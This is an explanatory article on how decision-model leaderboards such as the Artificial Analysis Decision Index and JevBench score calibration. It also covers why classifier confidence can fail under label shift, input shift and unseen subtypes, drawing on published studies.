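For years, public leaderboards for classifiers did not score confidence. One of the best known, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), appeared in 2018 and combines nine tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE scores seven tasks by accuracy, two of them also by F1, and the remaining two by correlation coefficients. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the classifier flags). Developers submit predictions without probabilities, so two classifiers that predict the same labels get the same GLUE score, even if one is calibrated and the other is certain of everything. Temperature scaling cannot improve the score because it changes no labels.

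At least two leaderboards for decision models, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index and JevBench, score confidence. Both publish their rules, so anyone can work out what a developer would gain by changing a model's probabilities.

### The Artificial Analysis Decision Index

Artificial Analysis released version 2 of the index on 8 November 2026, saying the changes were meant to better reflect real-world usefulness and "guard against benchmark gaming". The new headline metric is the Decision Score, which averages a model's payoff over all deferral thresholds. Version 2 also added three evaluations and dropped WildGuardTest, a test for guard models, because scores had become too high to separate the models.

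| Evaluation | Task | Weight in v1 | Weight in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | Answer 15 questions about each of 1,500 private documents | none | 30% |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | Make judgements about workplace documents | none | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | Answer private knowledge questions or choose "I don't know" | 25% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | Answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, or decline | 25% | 15% |
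| AA-Symmetry | Give the same answer when a question is reworded | none | 15% |
| When2Call | Handle requests that may need a software tool | 25% | 10% |

Version 2.1 keeps these weights but uses a revised AA-Symmetry. Five of the evaluations count by their Decision Score, while AA-Symmetry has its own rule. EvalSafe-O*NET-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark by TypeSafe, which also sells one of the competing models.

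Private datasets (AA-Paperclip and AA-Omniscience-Decision) now make up 45% of the index, up from 25%. Privacy matters for calibration as well as accuracy, because a model that has memorised the answers to public questions can assign a confidence of 1.0 to each and look perfectly calibrated. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave private test sets more weight in its main index, which ranks general language models, "to prevent gaming". Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 5 (2026) put the share of that index with private test sets or held-out answers at 60%.

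### When calibration makes up for accuracy

On AA-Paperclip, a model passes a document only if all 15 answers are right. Clef passed 36% of the documents with a Brier score of 0.27, while Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24% with a Brier score of 0.15. The formula 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score) gives both models 54.5. Similarly, GLiDE v1.2 leads Drex Max v1.1 by 60 to 58 on metrics that ignore confidence, but Drex Max is slightly ahead on the overall index, where both scores round to 73.

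These results suggest that the Decision Score does not simply reward high confidence. With a confidence of 1.0 on every document, Clef would have scored 36, equal to its accuracy, and Celeris would have scored 24.

Artificial Analysis attributes the tie to Celeris's better calibration, but part of the difference in Brier scores comes from accuracy. Below 50% accuracy, a model that is right less often tends to have a lower Brier score, because low confidence is then close to the outcome more often. If Clef had stated a confidence of 0.36 for every document, its Brier score would have been 0.23. Celeris would have had 0.18 by stating 0.24 every time. Clef lost 2 points because its actual probabilities were worse than its constant, while Celeris gained 1.6 points because its probabilities were better than its own.

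The two published numbers don't show whether Clef was overconfident. It would get a Brier score of 0.27 if it stated a confidence of 0.56 for every document, which would be overconfident, or 0.16, which would be underconfident. A buyer would need to know which, because an overconfident model lets mistakes through without review and an underconfident one sends too many documents to reviewers.

Clef and Celeris also scored only 4.5 points more, at 54.5, than a program would get by guessing all 15 answers at random and stating the true chance of each guess. Such a program almost never passes a document, its confidence in each document is close to 0, and it scores 50.

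### Fifteen answers scored as one

Each document in AA-Paperclip requires five decisions and ten extracted facts. Artificial Analysis multiplies the model's 15 answer probabilities to get its confidence for the whole document. If errors are independent, the true chance of passing is also the product of the chances that each answer is right. Drex Max gets 97% of its answers right, and 0.97 to the 15th power is 0.63, which matches the share of documents it passes. Claude Haiku 5.5, a general language model from Anthropic, gets 99% of answers right. The same calculation gives 0.86, but it passes 92% of documents. Rounding can account for the difference, because an accuracy of 99.45% rounds to 99% and gives a pass rate of 92%.

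Multiplying confidences across a document's answers increases the penalty for slight overconfidence. If every answer were scored separately, a model that gets 97% of answers right but assigns each a confidence of 0.99 would lose 0.02 points out of 100 for overconfidence. On whole documents, its confidence is 0.86 when the true chance of being right is 0.63, and it loses 2.6 points, more than a hundred times as much.

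Multiplying the probabilities can also penalise a model whose individual probabilities are accurate. Suppose that 3% of the documents are illegible, and a model gets every answer wrong on those and every answer right on the rest. It gives each answer a probability of 0.97, which matches its accuracy. But its computed confidence for each document is only 0.63, even though it passes 97% of them, and it loses 5.7 points. Drex Max doesn't seem to have this problem. It gets all five decisions right on 71% of documents and all ten extractions right on 88%. If the two were independent, it would pass 62% of documents, close to the actual 63%.

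Those figures also imply that Drex Max is right on about 93% of individual decisions and 99% of individual extractions. It therefore gets roughly one decision in 15 wrong, although its overall score is 97%.

### Declining to answer

AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice each include an option to decline. Artificial Analysis words it in ten ways, which makes it harder to train a model on one fixed phrase. Any probability a model puts on this option lowers p, its probability for the answer. If the model puts all its probability there, p is 0 and the question scores 50.

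Declining to answer earns 50 points, which is a good score on hard questions. If a model is right 18% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns it 42.8 points on average, and stating an honest 0.18 earns 51.6. Declining is 7.2 points better than overconfidence and only 1.6 points worse than honesty, so a developer can collect most of the reward for calibration by teaching the model to decline.

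Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 took first place in version 2.1 of the Decision Index with 77 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026). On HLE-MultiChoice it attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50% for its predecessor, Snap 1.2. Its score rose even though its accuracy over all questions fell from 9% to 2%. Dividing accuracy by the share attempted shows that Snap 1.2 was right on about 18% of the questions it attempted and Snap 1.3 on about 9%. This share should go up if a model drops the questions it is most likely to get wrong, so Snap 1.3 apparently did not choose well which questions to decline.

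For a company, fewer wrong answers may still be an improvement, because a person or a stronger model can take the questions the model declines. The change on HLE-MultiChoice probably contributed little to Snap 1.3's overall rank. The model also gained 6 points on AA-Paperclip, where it passed 69% of documents, up from 62%, and 11 points on AA-Symmetry. After weighting, those two gains account for about 3.5 points of the rise from 73 to 77.

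### Consistency across wordings

Some small models change their answers when the options are reordered. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026), the results page of JevBench, reports an extreme case. An open model built on Qwen3.5-4B was right on 72% of yes-or-no questions about whether an answer was acceptable, but on only 21% when "no" was listed before "yes".

AA-Symmetry tests for this with 120 questions and 440 variations on them, in which the options are in a different order, the labels are swapped or a yes-or-no question is negated. The Symmetry Score for a question is 0 if the model's most probable option changes between forms. Otherwise it is

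1 − (largest r − smallest r), where r = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p is the probability of the chosen option in each form and K is the number of options. Jev uses the same rescaling for its confidence figure. If p ranges from 0.70 to 0.80 on a question with two options, r ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the score is 0.8. A classifier that always gives one option a probability of 1.0 scores a perfect 1, even if that option is wrong, because the formula does not use the correct answer.

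A model that declines to answer every time also gets a perfect score. In version 2, two Baseten models, Mammoth 27B and Elephant 9B, led AA-Symmetry with 96 and 93. Artificial Analysis attributed this to "a high abstention rate", as the models chose "I don't know" with high confidence in every form of a question. Mammoth kept the same answer across all forms on 99% of questions, compared with 91% for Drex Max and 67% for Clef. Mammoth's result is little evidence of how consistent its answers are when it doesn't abstain.

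Unlike the Decision Score, the Symmetry Score is not a proper scoring rule, and a developer can raise it by changing the temperature. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the raw score for "yes" is 2.0 above the score for "no" in one wording and 3.0 above it in another. The probabilities of "yes" are then 0.88 and 0.95, which gives a Symmetry Score of 0.86. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps, which makes the probabilities 0.982 and 0.998 and raises the score to 0.97. If every question behaved like this, the model would gain 11 points on AA-Symmetry and 1.7 on the whole index. A very high temperature would also raise the score. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.57, and the score is 0.95.

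A lower temperature makes the model overconfident, which the other evaluations penalise, but the penalty on single questions is small. If the model's calibrated confidence is 0.924 and it outputs 0.993, it loses 0.24 points. On these questions alone, the index would therefore reward overconfidence. AA-Paperclip reverses this because, with 15 such answers per document, the model would output 0.90 when its true chance of passing is 0.31. It would lose about 18 points on AA-Paperclip and more than 5 on the index. This deters overconfidence only if the developer uses one temperature throughout, since a model that is calibrated on long documents but overconfident on short questions could still gain on the index.

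AA-Symmetry also has few questions for its weight. Its 120 questions count for 15% of the index, so each is worth an eighth of a point, and a change on eight questions can move a model's score by a full point. When version 2 came out, the top three decision models were within one point of each other.

### When price and speed count

Artificial Analysis reports cost and speed separately from its index. In version 2, the cost of a million tasks ranged from $14 for Celeris-1.1 Decision to $859 for Clef. JevBench combines cost and speed with intelligence and calibration in a single score. Version 1.2, which Benchmark Heaven scored on 20 September 2026, uses 534 decisions to rate each system from 0 to 100 on each of the four. The JevBench Score is the geometric mean of these ratings (the fourth root of their product), so one low rating lowers the score sharply.

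| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | JevBench Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | 1 |
| SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | 15 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general language model, has the best calibration of all the systems and scores higher than Jev on intelligence, but it ranks fifteenth. It costs 59 cents per thousand decisions, compared with 4 cents for Jev. The geometric mean of intelligence and calibration alone would be 96 for DeepSeek and 86 for Jev.

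A given percentage increase on any axis has the same effect on a geometric mean. Raising Jev's calibration from 83 to 97 would add about 3 points to its JevBench Score, and so would raising its cost rating from 52 to 61. On the published figures, the cost rating rises by about 9 points each time the price halves. TypeSafe could therefore raise Jev's score as much by cutting its price from 4 cents per thousand decisions to 2 as by matching DeepSeek's calibration. For a company that spends an hour correcting each misrouted ticket, saving 2 cents per thousand tickets is negligible, while better calibration could be worth a great deal.

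The classifier.dev service illustrates the same point with a single model. According to the service, its fast tier runs Jev. It sells access by subscription, and a customer who used the full daily allowance would pay a third of a cent per thousand decisions. JevBench rates the service 90 for intelligence, the same as Jev, and 78 for calibration, which is lower than Jev's rating. Its total of 84.8 is still more than 9 points higher than Jev's because it is cheaper and faster. Benchmark Heaven lists it outside the ranking so that the same model does not appear there twice.

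Visitors to the JevBench page can choose other weights, but all four alternative presets leave calibration out. A buyer who cares about reliability can set the weights for speed and cost to zero. The four separate ratings are more useful to that buyer than the total, where a low price may offset poor calibration.

### Private tests and new domains

The Jev Decision Index is an unofficial project by apolinário, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, to find out which open models come closest to Jev. Despite the similar name, it has no connection to Artificial Analysis. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (박, 2026) reports that in early October the project ran 70 models on the same 38 benchmarks and the same type of graphics processor. The scoring code is public. Jev led with 57.91, and the best open model scored 57.44. On JevBench, which had by then added new entrants, Jev was third. 박 advises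 buyers to check what each leaderboard measures before they choose a model.

The index has since added private tests. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), the index's "Full" score on 19 October was made up of 20% public benchmarks, 50% private tests of the same skills, and 30% private tasks from new domains. The Stochastic Parrot is machine-written, so its account is weaker evidence than the maintainers' own rules would be. It reports that Jev ranked 20th on the public benchmarks alone and 13th of 174 on the Full score.

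The split separates private tests of familiar skills, which show whether a model has memorised public questions, from tasks in new domains, which show how it does on a different kind of input. AA-Paperclip is private, but its documents are resumes, receipts, invoices and machine learning papers, and developers of decision models can find as many of these as they like to train on. A good score shows that a model can handle invoices it has not seen, which is an achievement, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on an insurer's handwritten accident reports.

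Even the 30% for new domains has limits, because those domains are new compared with the public part of the index but may not be new to a given model. Only the maintainers run the private tests, so a buyer cannot read the questions and compare them with the company's own inputs. A public test allows that comparison but is easier to train on.

박 notes that the Jev Decision Index and JevBench both use English data, and that only two of the Index's 70 models include Korean among their listed languages. A Korean company can therefore learn almost nothing from the scores about the models' confidence on its own customers' messages, and 박 recommends testing the models directly.

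### From the rules to a company's own inputs

Published rules are good evidence about incentives. They show, for example, that claiming certainty on every question is a losing strategy on AA-Paperclip, that HLE-MultiChoice rewards declining to answer, and that a price cut can make up for poor calibration on JevBench. But they don't show how a particular developer responded. Snap's total rose from 68 to 73 to 77 over three versions, which could have happened whether Subquadratic improved the model's judgement in general or adapted it to the kinds of questions in the index.

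The rules also cannot determine what happens on other inputs. Suppose a model gets 97% of answers right on documents like those in AA-Paperclip and has learned to state 0.97. A company then uses it on delivery notes with an unusual layout, where it is right 93% of the time but still states 0.97. The model will report a 63% chance that all 15 answers are right, when the true chance is 34%. The Decision Score would penalise this heavily if the test included the delivery notes.

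Snap 1.3's tendency to decline may not carry over either. It declined most HLE-MultiChoice questions by choosing an option that Artificial Analysis had put on the list. If a company's routing form has no such option, the HLE-MultiChoice score does not show whether the model would spread its probability evenly over the teams or put 0.97 on one of them.

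## Why calibration on one set of inputs need not hold on another

A classifier's calibration can change when its inputs change, even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, Molas went further and argued that Jev can't be calibrated for its customers. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different email. If both send Jev the same message with the same question, both get the same probability, because Jev's answer depends only on the request. That probability may be right for only one of them.

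ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives a formula that helps to test this argument. Take all the inputs x to which a model gives confidence p:

P(correct | p) = Σₓ P(correct | x) × P(x | p)

Here P(correct | x) is the chance that the model answers input x correctly, and P(x | p) is how common x is among inputs the model answers with confidence p. Both can differ between companies.

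Suppose a wholesaler and a school both receive the message "Please pay the attached invoice." At the wholesaler, 10% of such messages are spam. At the school, whose suppliers never bill by email, 90% are. A filter that uses only the text must give the message the same spam probability in both places. If it gives 50%, it is off by 40 percentage points in each, and any other number is further off in one of them. The filter could still be calibrated in both places, but only if opposite errors on other messages given the same probability cancelled these errors in each.

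Molas is right that no model can be calibrated for every possible user if it sees only the message, but that doesn't rule out approximate calibration on many tasks. Whether a customer is asking for a refund hardly depends on which company gets the message, so the same probability can work for nearly all companies. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, cite a test in which Deußer and colleagues ran Jev on 37 public datasets. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated overall, and most of the miscalibration was on datasets where its accuracy was low.

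The two companies can also send different inputs. The school can add to its request that its suppliers never bill by email, and a model that uses this information can give the school a higher spam probability than it gives the wholesaler. Not every model will do this reliably. Molas links to posts on X in which Jev gives a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin will land heads. The request contained the true chance, so differences between customers' data can't explain the error. This is a single example from social media, but it suggests testing models on questions whose answers have exact probabilities, and *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) includes such questions in its test set for decision models.

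### An average can hide a group

The same model can be calibrated differently at two companies, even if every message means the same at both, because the mix of messages differs. Suppose 95% of a bank's messages are in English and 5% in Portuguese. Its classifier is right on 97% of the English messages and 57% of the Portuguese ones, and it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to all of them. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence on the Portuguese messages is 38 points too high. Out of 10,000 messages, it gets 500 wrong, including 215 of the 500 in Portuguese. No confidence threshold can separate these errors from the correct answers, because every message has the same confidence.

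If the bank then expands in Brazil and the Portuguese share rises to 30%, overall accuracy falls to 85% while the classifier's confidence stays at 0.95. The ECE rises from zero to 0.10, although accuracy within each language is unchanged. A classifier with a confidence of 0.57 on Portuguese inputs and 0.97 on the rest would have stayed calibrated with any mix of the two.

The same can happen with groups of people. In Roitman's example, a model states 80% confidence for two demographic groups but is right 85% of the time for one and 70% for the other. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Checking it requires labelled examples from every group. A test of 500 messages from the bank would contain about 25 in Portuguese, and accuracy measured on 25 messages has a standard error of about 10 points. The bank would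 probably notice a gap of 38 points but could easily miss one of 10, and it would notice neither unless someone split the results by language.

### When the base rate changes

Developers often balance their data so that rare classes are well represented. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that many medical models are trained on more balanced data than they are used on. A forum has the same mismatch if it chooses a classifier using a benchmark where half the posts are abusive, but only 1% of its own posts are.

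Suppose the classifier gives a 0.99 probability of abuse to 49.5% of abusive posts and 0.5% of harmless ones, on both the benchmark and the forum.

| 20,000 posts from | Abusive posts at 0.99 | Harmless posts at 0.99 | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark (10,000 abusive, 10,000 harmless) | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| The forum (200 abusive, 19,800 harmless) | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The classifier scores harmful and harmless posts the same way on the forum as on the benchmark, but harmless posts are so much more common on the forum that its rare mistakes on them are as numerous as the harmful posts it correctly identifies. Of the posts it gives a 0.99 probability of being harmful, 99% are harmful on the benchmark but only 50% on the forum.

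Anyone who knows both base rates can calculate this from Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The correction multiplies the stated odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones, which here gives 99 × (1/99) / 1 = 1, or a probability of 0.50. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

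Here p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and π and π′ are the old and new base rates. The result holds only if the inputs within each class are unchanged, meaning the forum's abusive posts resemble the benchmark's abusive posts, and likewise for harmless posts.

With two classes, the correction doesn't change the ranking of posts, but it changes the thresholds a great deal. If the forum wants to delete a post unread only when the chance of abuse is at least 95%, it must set its threshold at a stated probability of about 0.9995. Some providers don't return numbers that precise. Iqbal and colleagues report that Jev's interface rounds to two decimals, so a returned 0.99 can stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995. After correction, that range becomes 0.40 to 0.67.

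A classifier can also become underconfident in some of its answers. In an example by Roitman, a safety classifier is calibrated when 20% of posts are unsafe, and the share later rises to 35%. Correcting for this change multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 2.15, so a stated 0.6 should be 0.76 and a stated 0.8 should be 0.90. The classifier is now underconfident when it answers "unsafe". It is overconfident when it answers "safe", although Roitman calls the whole model underconfident. A post with a stated unsafe probability of 0.2 gets the answer "safe" with a confidence of 0.8, but only 65% of such posts are now safe.

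A company that doesn't know its new base rate can sometimes estimate it from unlabelled inputs. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. The procedure starts with the old base rate as its estimate, adjusts every predicted probability to match that estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

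Suppose a classifier returns only 0.9 or 0.1 and is calibrated on a benchmark where half the posts are abusive. On a forum where 10% of posts are abusive, it gives 0.9 to nine-tenths of the abusive posts and a tenth of the harmless ones. These make up 18% of all posts, and only half of them are abusive, so the classifier is not calibrated on the forum. The average score, 0.24, is a first estimate of the share of posts that are abusive. Adjusting the scores to that share and averaging them again gives 0.16, and further rounds give 0.13 and 0.12. The estimate settles at the true rate of 0.10 and requires no labels from the forum.

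*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that correcting for a change in base rate works in general only if the classifier was fully calibrated on the old data and is reasonably accurate. Decision models have usually not been trained on the customer's task, so they also lack an old base rate to start from. Iqbal and colleagues used Jev's average prediction on earlier unlabelled examples instead. When they simulated changes of base rate in a collection of hateful and offensive posts, the correction lowered Jev's ECE only from 0.271 to 0.254. Most of the error existed before the change, and removing it required labels.

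### Inputs, base rates and labelling rules

*Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes several kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed. The following examples show how three of them might look on a forum.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The right label for any given post | Gamers join and write "I'll destroy you tonight" about their matches |
| The base rate | What abusive posts and harmless posts look like | A harassment campaign brings ten times as many abusive posts of the usual kind |
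| The labelling rule | The posts | Moderators start to ban insults against politicians, which they used to allow |

The harassment campaign is the easiest to correct for without labels, because the log-odds formula applies as long as the campaign's posts resemble earlier abuse. Flores and colleagues find this assumption reasonable when the class produces the features. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than another and still cause the same symptoms.

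A classifier that gave the true probability for every possible post would stay calibrated on any set of inputs. Real classifiers misjudge some posts, and a new set of inputs can contain a larger share of those posts. If the new set only mixes familiar groups in different proportions, the old labels are enough to predict the effect. The bank could have predicted its drop to 85% from its known accuracy in each language and a count of incoming messages by language. This method doesn't work for the gamers' posts if the old data contain none like them.

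Unlabelled posts contain no sign of a change in the moderators' labelling rule, because the same kinds of posts arrive before and after the change. A forum that uses a decision model can add the new rule to the question it gives the model, but it needs posts labelled under that rule to check whether the new probabilities are accurate.

When more posts receive high probabilities, a company may not know which change has occurred, and the wrong correction can make the probabilities less accurate. Suppose the gamers' jokes raise the share of posts given a probability of 0.9 from 18% to 34%, while abuse stays at 10% of all posts and the classifier still catches nine-tenths of it. The label-free procedure would estimate that 30% of posts are abusive and correct the 0.9 to 0.79. Only 26% of the posts given 0.9 are actually abusive, so the forum's earlier corrected figure of 0.50 would have been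 closer.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed base rate as one possible cause of miscalibration among several and tests whether the observed miscalibration fits it. Correcting for the exact base rate does not always help. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, a classifier missed every case of the highest risk level in records from another source. Correcting for the true base rate in those records changed nothing in any of five runs, because the classifier's probabilities no longer contained information that could separate the classes.

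### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one common type of network can be highly confident on inputs far from its training data. These networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

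If you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, you eventually enter a region where each category's raw score changes at a constant rate, and you never leave it. The category whose score rises fastest pulls further ahead, and softmax turns the gap into a confidence that approaches 1. With two categories and a gap that starts at 0 and grows by 0.2 per step, the confidence is 0.88 after 10 steps and 0.99995 after 50. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since a temperature of 2 only doubles the number of steps the network takes to reach a given confidence.

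The proof requires that no two categories have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. Text is even further from these conditions, because messages use tokens from a fixed vocabulary and most current text models rescale their internal values. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most language models, a final rescaling step keeps the values that reach the output layer within fixed bounds. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that in infinitely wide networks one such step anywhere keeps the expected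 outputs bounded. But bounded scores can still mean high confidence. With two categories, a gap of 5 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.993.

In other designs, confidence does fall with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that in radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, the probabilities approach an even split far from all those examples. For ReLU networks with two categories, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single value of each last-layer weight with a bell curve of plausible values. Far from the data, the uncertainty about the score then grows as fast as the score itself, so the confidence levels off below 1, though it may still be high if the bell curves are narrow. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature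 Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), they make the uncertainty grow faster than the score, which brings the confidence down to an even split.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tended to move towards the label frequencies of the training data as inputs became less familiar. They tested eight datasets, including product reviews classified by a small version of BERT, and dispute that ordinary networks usually become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In the image networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms largely determined the output. They found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. Even where it holds, confidence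 can stay high. For example, if 95% of the posts in the training data were harmless, a classifier that falls back on the training frequencies will label an unfamiliar post "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) shows that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee caution on distant inputs. The study generated points in a plane from known formulas, so the true probability of each of two classes could be calculated. All six methods tested were fairly well calibrated near the training data, almost all of which lay within a few dozen units of the centre. At distances of 700 to 1,000, most of the four neural-network methods gave the second class a probability of about 1. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that takes the distance to the training data into account, gave a probability near 0.5. According to the formulas,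 the networks' answer was right in one of the two datasets and wrong in the other. The test used two-dimensional points, which are very different from customer messages.

Softmax always divides all the probability among the listed options, so with K options the confidence in the top option can't fall below 1/K, even if none of them fits. A "none of the above" option helps only if the model uses it well, and Roitman warns that some decision models choose it too rarely and others too often. A base-rate correction can't restore a right answer that is missing from the list, because it only redistributes probability among the listed options.

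### What calibration permits for a single case

When inputs resemble those in the test, a company can use calibrated probabilities to predict its average error rate without labels. If a classifier routes 1,000 tickets with a confidence of 0.97 each, about 30 will go to the wrong team, which means about 30 hours of extra work if each correction takes an hour. The company can also use the costs of errors and reviews to set the confidence threshold below which it reviews a ticket.

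Calibration does not determine what probability a model assigns to any one input. ICLR Blogposts describes an image classifier that is right half the time. One confidence model might assign 0.5 to every image. Another might assign 0.8 to half of the images, of which the classifier gets 80% right, and 0.2 to the other half, of which it gets 20% right. Both confidence models are perfectly calibrated, but they assign different probabilities to the same image.

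Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that treating a calibrated probability as the truth is the best policy only for someone who has no other information about the case. Suppose an employee sees the payout ticket that Jev assigned to billing with a confidence of 0.97, and has just heard from a colleague that a software fault is blocking payouts. Even if 97% of all tickets with that confidence belong where Jev sends them, the share may be much lower during such a fault, and the employee should send this ticket to the technical team.

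## Controlled experiments with changed inputs

Researchers can measure how confidence behaves on unfamiliar inputs by keeping a classifier and its list of answers fixed and changing only the inputs. They know the right answers, so they can compare accuracy and confidence before and after the change. Let g be the classifier's mean confidence minus its accuracy on familiar inputs, in percentage points. If the change lowers accuracy by A points and mean confidence by C points, the new gap is

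g′ = g + A − C

Most of these experiments use photographs, which are easy to alter without changing what they show. A classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy on the original inputs stays calibrated on the altered ones only if both fall by the same amount. If it starts 10 points underconfident, its accuracy can fall up to 10 points more than its confidence without making it overconfident.

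### Early findings

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that neural networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that larger networks were worse. Temperature scaling often fixed the problem on familiar inputs. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration got worse as inputs differed more from the training data, and that methods that improved calibration on familiar inputs did not necessarily improve it on changed ones.

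In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and copies of those photographs with blur, pixelation and other damage at five strengths. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, but more slowly in newer designs such as the vision transformer. Classifiers that were well calibrated on the ordinary photographs also tended to be well calibrated on several sets of changed ones. Minderer and colleagues concluded that one could "reasonably hope" for the same under changes that nobody had anticipated.

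### New kinds of familiar things

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested classifiers on normal, undamaged pictures of subtypes that were missing from the training data. In their illustration, a network learns the category "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats, and is then tested on ships and deer. These still belong to the two categories, but the network saw no examples of them in training. A support classifier is in a similar position when customers start to complain about a new kind of charge that the billing team should still handle.

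Su and colleagues' largest test used 25 broad ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 held back. Two more tests came from BREEDS, a benchmark designed for such splits, one with 17 categories of living things and the other with 26 of objects. The iNaturalist test used 25 biological orders as categories, with 3,427 species in the training data and another 3,427 held back. They also used CIFAR-100, a set of very small images. On each dataset they trained up to five kinds of network, from AlexNet (2012) to the much newer ConvNeXt. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used medium-sized network.

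| Images | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | Mean confidence | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 points |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |

Across all networks, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on ImageNet, BREEDS and CIFAR-100, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. ResNet-50's ECE rose from 2–10 points to 19–28, and the highest ECE for any network was 46.

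On unseen subtypes, confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on ImageNet, BREEDS and CIFAR-100, and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. A company that defers the least confident tenth of its cases would therefore catch fewer errors. Rescaling the probabilities can't fix this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

To compare new subtypes with visible damage, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage to the familiar photographs, each at the strength that lowered ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes had. Damage lowered mean confidence by 17.3 points on average, and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. On ImageNet, where accuracy fell by about 30 points, the network became roughly 12 points more overconfident on damaged photographs and 20 points more overconfident on new subtypes. Testing only on damaged photographs would therefore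 have understated the increase in overconfidence on new subtypes by almost half.

This is probably because a network trained only to answer "dog" does not need to learn the differences between breeds, so its internal representation of a new breed ends up close to those of the breeds it was trained on. Su and colleagues tried to detect new subtypes by their distance from the training examples in this representation, but this did slightly worse than chance. Low confidence was a better signal but still a weak one. A confidence cut-off that flagged 5% of the familiar images caught only 12 to 16% of the new subtypes on ImageNet and BREEDS, and 6% on iNaturalist.

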